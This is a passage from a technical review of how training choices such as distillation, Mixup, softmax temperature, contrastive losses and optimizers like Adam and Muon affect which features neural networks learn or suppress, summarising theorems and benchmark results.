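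The starting weights largely decide which of a class's two features a network learns, so different networks learn different features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that averaging the outputs of a modest number of independently trained networks reduces the error to at most 0.001μ. The average can use both features of every class because each feature was learned by at least one of the networks.

### What a teacher's predictions add

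In knowledge distillation, a new network, the student, learns to match the predictions of a trained model, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the average of many networks that together have learned all four features in the simple example. For an image of class 1, the teacher's outputs for the two classes are proportional to (2, 0.1). The 2 comes from v₁ and v₂, and the 0.1 from the trace of v₃ or v₄. A student that has learned v₃ but not v₄ outputs (2, 0) when the trace is v₄. It already classifies the image correctly, but it cannot match the teacher without learning v₄.

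Uniform label smoothing also gives class 2 a small target probability, but the target is the same whether the image contains a trace of v₃, a trace of v₄ or neither. A student can match it by giving the same output for every image of class 1, without learning more features. Responding to the traces would raise the loss, because the output would then vary between images. The teacher's labels are therefore useful because they vary with the features in each image, not just because they are less confident.

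Allen-Zhu and Li prove that distillation from such an average lets a single network reach a test error of at most 0.001μ, so ordinary training misses the second feature even though the network has room for it. They also prove that a network can improve by learning from just one other network of the same design, which they call self-distillation. For almost every class, each network has learned one of the two features, more or less independently of the other network. Together, they cover about three quarters of all the features, which reduces the test error from about 0.5μ to at most 0.26μ.

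Their experiments on CIFAR-100 show the predicted ordering:

| Network | Trained on ordinary labels | Average of ten networks | Distilled from the ten | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

If distillation taught each student all the features, averaging several students should add little. For the larger network, averaging ten students raised accuracy by 1.1 points, from 83.8% to 84.9%, while averaging ten ordinary networks raised it by 3.2 points. Averaging ResNet-34 students still added two points, so they probably had not all learned the same features. These comparisons fit the theory, but they measure accuracy, which could have improved for other reasons.

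Allen-Zhu and Li also tried distillation on linearized networks. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten of them raised accuracy from 66.7% to 70.5%, but a single network distilled from the average reached only 66.0%. Distillation seems to help only when a network can form new features, a process that the linearized theory in *Gradient Starvation* leaves out.

Soft labels from a teacher can also preserve features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained networks on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and measured how similar the features used for different classes were. Networks trained on ordinary labels relied more and more on shared features until their accuracy on altered images peaked, at about the 108th of 200 passes through CIFAR-10. After that, both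 their use of shared features and their accuracy on altered images fell. In networks trained by distillation, which uses a teacher's soft labels, the use of shared features hardly changed between peak accuracy and the end of training.

Wei and colleagues propose that an ordinary label penalizes any evidence for "truck" in a picture of a car, so the network eventually stops using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. Soft labels from a teacher network that gives "truck" some probability reduce this penalty. This mechanism differs from saturation because the remaining loss pushes the network away from shared features. Wei and colleagues tested the idea mainly in adversarial training, where the perturbations keep the loss relatively high, so the effect may matter less in ordinary training.

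A student model can also learn shortcuts from its teacher's labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines large models trained on labels produced by smaller ones. Including more minority-group examples in the larger model's training data increased that model's advantage over its teacher, both on average and on the worst group, when the teacher had learned from balanced data. The same change reduced the advantage when the teacher had learned the shortcut. Such a teacher mislabels more of the examples in balanced data, and the student learns from those mistakes.

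### Blending pairs of images

A network can also learn several features without a teacher if using them together makes its output steadier. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of Mixup that always averages two examples with equal weight. If the examples come from different classes, each class gets a target probability of one half.

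In the simplest dataset, an example of a class is βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the class's two features and β varies between 0.1 and 0.9, so when one feature is strong, the other is weak. A linear model that gives both features a weight of w outputs βw + (1 − β)w = w for every example of the class. If the model does the same for all classes, with no positive weight on the features of other classes, it gives both classes the same logit for an average of a cat image and a dog image, as the target requires. If the model relies only on v₁, the class whose image contains more of its own v₁ gets more than half of the probability, and training then pushes the model towards v₂.

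Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a linear model can approach the lowest possible loss on these averages by giving equal weight to both features of every class. With enough data, this is almost certainly the only way. They also compare the gradients that raise the weaker feature's weight. With k classes, if the stronger feature's weight exceeds the weaker one's by at least log k, this gradient is at least of order 1/k² under Midpoint Mixup. Under cross-entropy, it can be far smaller, for example at most of order 1/k⁴ when the gap is 50 log k. Such a gap does not arise naturally when a linear model trains on this dataset, so their main theorems concern a nonlinear network much like Allen-Zhu and Li's.

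For that network, they count a feature as learned if the network still classifies examples correctly when the class's other feature is removed. With cross-entropy, it learns exactly one feature for almost every class, while with Midpoint Mixup it learns both for every class. Both networks classify all the training examples correctly, and one feature per class is also enough for ordinary test examples, so their results differ only on examples that are missing a feature.

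Chidambaram and Ge explain why the earlier result does not contradict the theorem that Mixup uses only the feature with the lowest variance. Each feature in this dataset varies a lot by itself, but their sum is always 1, so the combination with the lowest variance weights them equally. A linear model trained with label smoothing would also weight them equally, because only equal weights give every example the same margin. If v₁ had a fixed strength and v₂ varied independently, both methods would favour v₁.

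To test the idea on real images, Chidambaram and colleagues attached to each training image a second image from another class, always the same one for a given class. They multiplied the original by a random number γ between 0 and 1 and the attached image by 1 − γ. In the test data, they left the original unchanged and replaced the attached image with zeros. The table gives test errors averaged over five runs. Ordinary Mixup combined two examples in randomly varying proportions.

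| Training method | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.6% | 27.8% | 69.3% |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary Mixup | 9.7% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Both kinds of Mixup reduced the error, although the gain from Midpoint Mixup on Fashion-MNIST was about the size of the variation between runs. Mixup often improves accuracy on ordinary images as well, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the attached images. Chidambaram and colleagues had first tried attaching random vectors instead of images, but training error fell to zero immediately and test accuracy dropped to nearly chance, too low to compare the methods. The minimum-variance theorem would predict this outcome if each class had its own fixed vector, because a fixed vector varies much less within a class than photographs do.

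## What does the softmax temperature change?

Label smoothing and soft labels change the targets that a network trains towards. Temperature leaves the targets alone and changes how large a logit must be to count as confident. The softmax divides every logit by the temperature, or equivalently multiplies it by the inverse temperature β. With two classes, the loss on an example becomes log(1 + e^(−βm)), and its gradient weight is

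g(m) = β/(1 + e^(βm))

| Margin | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0495 | 0.45 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.27 | 0.00045 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.0067 | almost 0 |

The softmax temperature discussed here applies throughout a network's own training. Changing the temperature after training alters only the network's confidence, and in distillation a high temperature softens the teacher's labels.

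At first sight, a high temperature (a small β) should help secondary features, because the gradient fades more slowly. At β = 0.1, an example with a margin of 5 keeps three quarters of its initial gradient weight, compared with about 1% at β = 1. But a linear model can cancel the temperature by growing larger weights. If v = βw denotes the scaled weights, then

v′ = β² Σᵢ sᵢ/(1 + e^(v·sᵢ))

where sᵢ is again the vector of signed features. The factor β² changes only the speed. A model that starts at zero therefore has the weights w₁(β²t)/β after time t, where w₁ is its path at β = 1. On separable data it ends in the maximum-margin direction at any temperature. If the weights start elsewhere, β also rescales the starting point.

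Temperature still matters if training stops early. On the small dataset where a shortcut fails on 5% of examples, the shortcut's weight after 100 units of time is 88% of the core feature's weight when β = 0.1, 41% when β = 1 and 18% when β = 10. Dividing the learning rate by β² would remove these differences.

### Weight decay and the link to squared loss

Weight decay penalizes the larger weights needed to offset a smaller β. In terms of v, the penalty (c/2)‖w‖² becomes (c/2β²)‖v‖², so dividing β by 10 has the same effect on the final direction as multiplying the weight decay by 100. In the numerical example from *Gradient Starvation*, with strengths of 6 and 2 and c = 0.1, the secondary response is 6% of the dominant one at β = 1. This ratio approaches 14% as β grows and 1.6% as β shrinks towards zero.

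In the high-temperature limit, every gradient weight stays near β/2, whatever the network has learned. Strengthening the dominant feature then has no effect on the secondary response, so there is no starvation as the theory defines it, even though the secondary feature's share is at its smallest. Each response is proportional to the product of the initial gradient and the feature's squared strength. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) notes that a single gradient step of a suitable size gives the same solution. In the low-temperature limit, a few examples may determine the solution, so the paper recommends balancing β against the weight decay.

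High-temperature cross-entropy also resembles squared loss. While βm is small,

g(m) ≈ β/2 − β²m/4 = (β²/4)(2/β − m)

which is the gradient weight of a squared loss with a target margin of 2/β. For β = 0.1 the target is 20. The approximation is good at margin 10, where it gives 0.025 and the true weight is 0.027. At margin 20, however, squared loss would stop, while cross-entropy still has a weight of 0.012 and keeps raising the margin. The two losses therefore agree only while the logits are small compared with 1/β.

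Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, make the agreement last by also smoothing the labels until they are almost uniform. If the smoothing matches β, the target margin with two classes is 2 instead of 2/β, and the logits stay in the range where the approximation holds. They prove that a linear model then predicts the same classes as one trained with squared loss.

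They used this result to test whether some useful features are merely slow to learn. After training a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy, they replaced its last layer with the weights that the approximate dynamics would reach after infinite training time. This lowered the test error when some labels were randomized but made no difference when the labels were clean. So in the noisy case, the earlier layers contained useful information that the last layer had been slow to use.

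### How far a nonlinear network has to travel

In a nonlinear network, growing the logits can change the balance between features. For example, the diagonal linear network from earlier, with signed features (2, 1) and parameters that start at 0.1, reaches a loss of 0.31 when βm = 1, where m is the margin. If we stop training there, the secondary feature supplies 20% of the margin at β = 10 (m = 0.1), 7% at β = 1 (m = 1), and 2% at β = 0.1 (m = 10). Training follows the same path each time, but a higher temperature (smaller β) takes the network further along it before the loss reaches 0.31.

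Agarwala and colleagues studied when general networks begin to behave nonlinearly. They define an effective learning rate, ηβ², where η is the ordinary learning rate. Early in training, networks with the same scaled logits βz and the same effective learning rate behave alike, whatever β is. Two timescales then describe what happens:

- The logits change substantially after a time proportional to ‖βz₀‖/(ηβ²), where z₀ stands for the initial logits on the training set.
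- The network departs from its linear approximation after a time proportional to β/(ηβ²).

For a given effective learning rate, a network with a small β therefore leaves the linear regime sooner, perhaps before it has learned much, while one with a large β can stay nearly linear throughout training. This matters for suppression because a linearized network can only reweight the features it started with.

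Agarwala and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, varying β and the initial size of the scaled logits independently. Test accuracy depended strongly on β but hardly on the initial size, unless that was very large. By the end of training, the scaled logits had reached similar sizes in nearly all the networks, so the networks were about equally confident even though their accuracy differed. They concluded that β affects generalization through the dynamics of training rather than through the final confidence.

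The best β was about 0.01 for a network without batch normalization and about 10 for one with it. Values below 0.01 made training unstable. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with β = 0.3 reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the standard network and 77.2% with label smoothing. Agarwala and colleagues left open whether one could predict the best value. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (Hasegawa and Sakai, 2025) proposes a formula based on the number of dimensions in the representation, with corrections for the number of classes and task difficulty.

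Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, looked more directly at what networks learn by measuring the numerical rank of the logits, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the rank was 947 under standard training but 128 when the initial logits were small, which is equivalent to a high temperature. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the corresponding ranks were 99 and 72.

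Masarczyk and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for the diagonal network. At a high temperature, the predicted probabilities start out nearly equal, so the network has to enlarge its logits to lower the loss. The logits grow fastest along the few directions that are already strong. These directions align across layers, so their growth multiplies with depth. A layer's gradient cannot have a higher rank than its input activations, which makes it hard for the weaker directions to catch up. They saw the same low rank when they applied squared error to the softmax outputs, so the effect does not depend on the tail of cross-entropy.

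The lost directions mattered for images from other datasets. Masarczyk and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to each layer and compared the last layer's accuracy on these images with the best layer's. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 5% from the best layer to the last with standard training, and by 22% with small initial logits. Small initial logits did make the networks better at detecting unfamiliar images. VGG-19, an older design whose logits already start out small, had a low rank on CIFAR-100 even with standard training, and reducing its logits further changed the rank but little else.

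High temperature keeps more gradient on an example at any given margin, but it also requires larger margins, and in these networks the strongest directions supplied most of the growth. These results go against the idea that slower saturation preserves more features.

### When the logits cannot grow

If the logits are bounded, the network cannot cancel the temperature. For example, if no margin can exceed 1, then at β = 1 an example with a margin of 0.2 has a gradient weight of 0.45 and one with a margin of 1 has a weight of 0.27, so even the most confident example still contributes. At β = 10, the weights are 1.19 and 0.00045, so the less confident example counts about 2,600 times as much as the confident one, which contributes almost nothing.

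To see how this affects features, we fix the length of a linear model's weight vector at 1 and minimize the loss on the two small datasets from the discussion of tails. In the first dataset, a useful secondary feature occurs only in the easy examples, and in the second, a shortcut fails on the hard ones.

| β | First dataset: secondary weight divided by dominant weight | Second dataset: shortcut weight divided by core weight |
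|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.13 |
| Limit of large β | 0 | 0 |

A high temperature here acts much like a power tail, preserving whichever feature works on the easy examples.

Some image classifiers have bounded logits by design. In a cosine softmax, each logit is the cosine of the angle between the image's representation and a weight vector for the class, divided by the temperature, plus a constant for each class. Kornblith and colleagues trained such networks on ImageNet at several temperatures, then trained linear classifiers on the last-layer features to recognize car models and flowers. Class separation measures how tightly the features cluster by class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

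| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

The lowest temperature gave the worst accuracy on ImageNet but the most useful features for nearly all the other tasks. Early saturation may explain why. With 1,000 classes, an example saturates when its logit lead reaches about 11.9. Ignoring the constants, this corresponds to a cosine lead of 0.12 at a temperature of 0.01, but 0.95 at 0.08. At the higher temperature, training keeps pulling images of a class together long after the network classifies them correctly, and the details that distinguish them fade. If this is right, early saturation preserved those details, though the original network may not have used them.

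Logit normalization is a related method that divides the vector of logits by its length and by a temperature. The network can then no longer lower the loss by scaling up its logits, only by changing their direction. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as a temperature that depends on the input, because an image with a longer logit vector gets a proportionally higher temperature. The method needs at least two logits, since a single one would keep only its sign.

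Because the normalized logits have a fixed length, the loss has a minimum above zero. For ten classes and a temperature of 1, Wei and colleagues give a lower bound of 0.80. The actual minimum is about 1.42, because the correct entry of a unit vector can exceed nine equal wrong ones by at most 1.05. The correct class therefore gets a probability of at most 24%. This makes training difficult, and Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, which raises the largest possible gap to about 26. The best direction is the same for every image of a class, so normalization also favors even margins, as the logit penalty does.

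Their networks were much better at detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, they also accepted 15.7% of images from other datasets, down from 49.5%. The confidence scores improved, but this does not show that the networks had learned more features. In Kornblith and colleagues' comparison, logit normalization raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.8% but lowered accuracy on cars from 60.3% to 45.4%.

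### Temperature in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. Given one altered version of an image, such as a crop, the network has to pick out another version of the same image from among many other images, called negatives. It represents each image as a vector of length 1. The loss divides the similarities between these vectors by the temperature, then applies a softmax and cross-entropy. The similarities are cosines, so the logits are bounded and the network cannot cancel the effect of the temperature by scaling them up.

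A negative's share of the gradient is proportional to e^(similarity/temperature). If two negatives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the image, the more similar one gets 3.3 times as much weight at a temperature of 0.5 and about 160,000 times as much at 0.05. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that the loss depends only on the nearest negative as the temperature approaches zero and weights all negatives equally as it approaches infinity. Both extremes give poor results.

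The temperature also changes which features the network learns. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) used images that varied independently in colour, shape and texture, and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the representation. At high temperatures, the networks represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. At low temperatures, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Most negatives differ in colour from the image they are compared with, so colour is enough to reject them, but the most similar negatives share its colour, so the network needs other features to distinguish them from the image.

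Two of the paper's theorems help explain the trade-off. In an idealized setting with unlimited negatives and uniformly distributed features, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents a given feature or discards it, so training more thoroughly would not necessarily bring back a suppressed feature. If every comparison is between images that have the same value of some feature, the best network discards that feature, which is why concentrating on similar negatives can make a network worse at representing colour.

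Colour suppressed the other features even at high temperatures such as 0.5, and saturation can't account for this. With 500 negatives of similarity 0, a perfect match at that temperature gets a probability of only 1.5%, so the matching pair keeps nearly all its gradient weight.

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured how suppression depends on the strength of the dominant feature. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 pixels across and enlarged the other. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could recognize the small digit from the learned representation.

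| Size of the other digit | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 80 | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network scored about 17%, so at the higher temperature the large digit suppressed the small one almost completely. The lower temperature delayed this but did not prevent it. Networks trained with labels recognized the small digit with at least 99% accuracy at every size.

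In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a random number to each image as extra input channels, the same for both versions of the image. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of the image, and fewer than 15 were enough to make the network ignore the image completely. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but gave worse results when there were no added bits. Replacing the softmax term with a different measure of how widely the representations spread did not help. Once the number distinguishes nearly all the images in a batch, the network gains little from also using the image, and each further bit would require a batch twice as large. This is a kind of saturation, but it comes from the task and not from cross-entropy's exponential tail.

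Robinson and colleagues proposed making each comparison harder by subtracting a small amount ε from the similarity of the matching pair and adding ε to that of every negative. Training averages this loss with the ordinary one. With ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.05, a match's probability drops from 99% to 64%, which restores much of its gradient. A network with unbounded logits could offset the shift by making them larger, but cosines are bounded, so it cannot do so here. In their experiments, the change improved colour, shape and texture together at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The restored gradient plausibly explains the improvement at 0.05, but the shift hardly changes the weights at 0.5, so the improvement there is harder to explain.

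Later methods try to avoid learning some features at the expense of others. *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) varies the temperature during training, so that the network alternates between features shared by groups of images and details of individual ones. This consistently improved the separation of classes when some were much rarer than others. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains in stages, each learning new features while preserving the earlier ones. A single temperature may also affect classes differently. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) found that, in one probabilistic version of contrastive learning, the effective sharpness varied between classes even when they shared a temperature.

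When contrastive learning uses labels, all images of a class count as matches. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) found that a temperature of 0.1 gave a ResNet-50 the best accuracy. But *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, for a small student network on CIFAR-100, increasing the temperature from 0.05 to 1 raised the effective number of dimensions in the representation from 16 to 32 and the accuracy of a linear classifier from 24% to 34%. It attributes this to low temperatures packing each class too tightly. In Kornblith and colleagues' networks, a high temperature packed the classes too tightly, so the temperature that preserves the most features seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

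## Would another optimizer remove the suppression under the same loss?

Saturation shrinks the whole gradient, which slows training. It also reduces the weight of confident examples in the gradient more than that of hard ones, which changes the direction of the step. A larger learning rate compensates for the slowdown, as does normalized gradient descent, which divides each step by the length of the gradient so that the parameters move at a constant speed. Neither changes the relative weights of the examples.

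Normalized steps therefore lead to the same maximum-margin solution, but much faster, as Nacson and colleagues showed. This can hurt a useful secondary feature. In the first small dataset from the discussion of tails, that feature's weight falls to 1% of the dominant one's after about 60 units of time at a constant speed of 1, instead of about 10^27. In the second dataset, the losing feature is a shortcut, so the faster convergence helps. The shortcut's weight falls to 11% of the core feature's after about 13 units of time instead of a million.

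### Rescaling each parameter separately

Adam, the default optimizer for many networks, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. At each step it changes the parameter by

−η · (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, often 10^(−8), that prevents division by zero. If the averages include only the latest gradient and ε is zero, the fraction is always +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by exactly η. This simplified version is sign descent, and Adam's first step is essentially the same.

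When every example has signed features (2, 1), gradient descent on a linear model splits the margin 4:1 between them, whatever the loss. Sign descent uses only the signs of the gradients, so it produces equal weights (s, s), which contribute 2s and s to the margin. The split is therefore 2:1 under the same loss, or under any other loss that still pushes the margins up.

The difference is larger in the diagonal linear network, where an early lead compounds under gradient descent but not under sign descent, which grows both parameters at the same speed. The table compares the methods under the exponential loss, for infinitely small steps.

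| Setting | Measure | Gradient descent, ordinary or normalized | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) data, linear model | Secondary share of the margin | 20% | 33% |
| (2, 1) data, diagonal network | Secondary share at margin 10 | 2% | 33% |
| First small dataset | Final secondary weight divided by dominant weight | 0 | 1 |
| Second small dataset | Final shortcut weight divided by core weight | 0 | 0 |

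In the first small dataset, sign descent also undoes the second effect of saturation. As the classifier becomes confident on the examples that contain the secondary feature, their gradient almost vanishes but stays positive, and sign descent uses only its sign. Adam may undo less of this effect. If a gradient shrinks quickly, Adam's running average of squared gradients still contains older, larger values, which makes the steps smaller. Once the gradient is well below ε, Adam behaves much like gradient descent.

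This advantage depends on each feature having its own parameter. Suppose the model receives the sum and difference of the two cues instead of the cues themselves, so every example has signed inputs (3, 1). Sign descent gives both inputs the same weight, so the secondary cue cancels out, because the sum plus the difference is twice the dominant cue. Gradient descent still gives the original 4:1 ratio.

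Sign descent also strengthens inputs that carry no information. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, with one core feature, a shortcut ten times as large and 298 noise inputs, the first step of sign descent gives all 300 inputs weights of the same size. On a new example, the core feature contributes 1 unit to the logit, the shortcut contributes 10, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 17. After one step of gradient descent, the shortcut contributes about 80 times as much as the core feature, but the noise contributes only about half as much as the core feature.

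Adam's long-run solution depends on how many examples it uses per step. If each step uses the whole training set, theory predicts that a linear classifier maximizes its smallest margin for a given size of its largest weight. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, instead converges to the ordinary maximum-margin solution, which maximizes the smallest margin for a given Euclidean norm of the weights. Results about sign descent therefore may not apply to Adam as people use it.

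### Suppression under a loss that never saturates

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with sign descent using the loss −m, whose gradient weight is 1 at every margin. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that also uses vertical position does better.

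When a network with one trained layer learns from unlimited data by gradient descent, all its hidden units provably end up responding to horizontal position alone, so the boundary is straight. With sign descent, the units that favour the right-hand class point diagonally up or down, and the boundary bends. Both theorems cover only a limited range of distances between the clusters relative to their spread. Each unit receives some gradient for vertical position, but under gradient descent the larger horizontal gradient determines the unit's direction, while sign descent gives the two equal weight.

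This loss does not saturate, so saturation cannot have caused the straight boundary. The proof shows that gradient descent can completely suppress a useful feature without the tail of the loss contributing.

The contrast is weaker if each cluster shrinks to a single point, because gradient descent then also produces some diagonal units. In one arrangement covered by the theorem, about 15% of all units are diagonal under gradient descent, compared with 30% under sign descent or a version of Adam with very long averages.

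Vasudeva and colleagues saw the same straight and bent boundaries when they trained on finite samples with cross-entropy. The bend improved test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Adam's boundary was less bent when each step used 50 examples instead of the whole training set.

In the two-moons experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, however, Adam did not restore the ignored vertical feature. One difference is that a straight line separates the shifted moons perfectly, whereas the clusters in Vasudeva's experiment overlap, so any straight boundary misclassifies some points. Vasudeva's network also started from very small weights and had a fixed output layer, so the data may not fully explain the different outcomes.

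### Adam on data with shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch in the corner of every zero and a green patch on the other digits. They used either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, or Adam, and stopped both at the same training loss. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86%.

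They then used images that each stacked a digit with a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, and the vehicle always did. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.0% | 84.7% |

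The network trained with Adam represented the vehicles better, but its predictions still followed the digit in most images where the digit and vehicle disagreed. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, both networks scored close to zero on ordinary test images, although the vehicles were still easier to recover from the network trained with Adam.

The learning rate may explain part of this gap. SGD started at 0.001 and Adam at 0.0001, and Vasudeva and colleagues report no search over other values for this dataset. A rate of 0.001 is low for SGD, and a higher rate alone can reduce reliance on shortcuts.

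A fairer comparison tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, using strings of 50 bits as inputs. The core feature was a complicated function of eight bits, and the shortcut was a single bit that matched the label 90% of the time. At comparable training loss, a classifier fitted to the network's last layer recovered the core feature with a correlation of 0.51 after SGD and 0.87 after Adam. Adam's networks learned the shortcut early but then largely lost it. Adam's advantage shrank with smaller starting weights, where the correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 for SGD and 0.84 to 0.89 for Adam.

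The results on four standard benchmarks were mixed. Three of the benchmarks were described earlier. In the fourth, MultiNLI, a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it can use negation words as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts".

| Dataset | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group | SGD, average | Adam, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
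| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

Adam's gains on photographs are within the variation between runs, even though it had a small search over learning rates and weight decays there while SGD had fixed settings. On CivilComments, SGD was also ten points behind in average accuracy, so it may have trained the language model poorly overall. MultiNLI is the best evidence for Adam among the four datasets, because the average accuracies are close but the worst-group accuracies differ by 13 points.

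### When the shortcut is the weaker feature

An optimizer that strengthens weak features helps only if the weak feature is the one worth learning. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested a case where it is not. Muon is a recent optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It adjusts each update so that all the update's non-zero singular values are roughly 1. The weights therefore move about equally far along strong and weak directions, whether or not those directions line up with single parameters.

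In a theoretical analysis of two-layer linear networks with squared loss, gradient descent from small starting weights learns the directions in the data one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. Gradient descent's ordering therefore does not require a saturating loss.

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a convolutional network with cross-entropy on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image at a position that indicated the class. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. When the pixel indicated a different class from the digit, the network trained with SGD ended up predicting the digit's class more often, while the one trained with Muon predicted the pixel's. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD on digits without it.

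This pattern fits the (2, 1) example. At low brightness the digit is the dominant feature, so SGD's preference for dominant features keeps it on the digit, while treating features equally promotes the shortcut. At high brightness the shortcut is dominant, so SGD stays on the shortcut and equal treatment promotes the digit. This result does not contradict Vasudeva and colleagues, whose shortcuts were the easier features. The peak accuracies are realistic only if someone can use images without the shortcut to choose when to stop training.

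Learning everything at once can also encourage memorization. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on some of the possible pairings between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. All pairings followed one simple rule. With SGD, the network learned the rule and handled the unseen pairings correctly, while with simplified Muon it fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the unseen ones.

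The evidence on normalization matches the arithmetic above. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) trained a linear model on three classes of unequal size. Ordinary and normalized gradient descent both favoured the dominant directions. Sign descent and Adam learned the directions more evenly than either and had a slightly lower loss on the worst class early in training, and simplified Muon did best.

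### Learning rate and weight decay

With infinitely small steps, the learning rate changes only how fast the weights move along their path during training. In practice, large steps can overshoot and take the weights off that path, so the learning rate can affect which features a network uses.

On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under cross-entropy differed by more than 20 points between settings of the learning rate and weight decay. All of these runs used Adam, and the settings mattered far more than the switch from SGD to Adam did in Vasudeva's comparison. Puli and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a large learning rate and strong weight decay make training unstable, which keeps the margins small. Their evidence is the loss curves of two runs that differ in both settings, so it is unclear which setting was responsible.

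Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose almost the reverse mechanism in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In their account, large learning rates make the logits grow quickly, so while the network still relies on the shortcut, it makes confident errors on the examples where the shortcut fails, and those examples come to dominate the loss.

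The experiments cover several network designs and both artificial and natural shortcuts. Most used a constant learning rate without weight decay and continued until the network classified every training example correctly. Larger learning rates consistently reduced reliance on the shortcut, up to the point where training broke down. They worked at least as well as changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties, or using focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that puts more emphasis on hard examples. Results with Adam were similar.

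A small calculation shows how overshooting could help by weakening the shortcut, even though it does not speed up learning of the core feature. Suppose the shortcut fails on 2.5% of examples, as in two of their datasets, and the model so far uses only the shortcut, with logits of size k. Under cross-entropy, the total push on the shortcut's weight is zero at k = 3.7. If a large step carries the model to k = 8, the examples where the shortcut works have almost no gradient left, so the examples where it fails push the shortcut's weight down. Meanwhile, the push on a core feature falls from 0.049 to 0.025.

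Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on unbiased test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from hard examples during training. They did not vary this share while keeping the learning rate fixed, so a high share could be a by-product of large steps rather than the reason they help. The two mechanisms could also operate at different times, with confident mistakes weakening the shortcut early and unstable steps keeping the margins small later.
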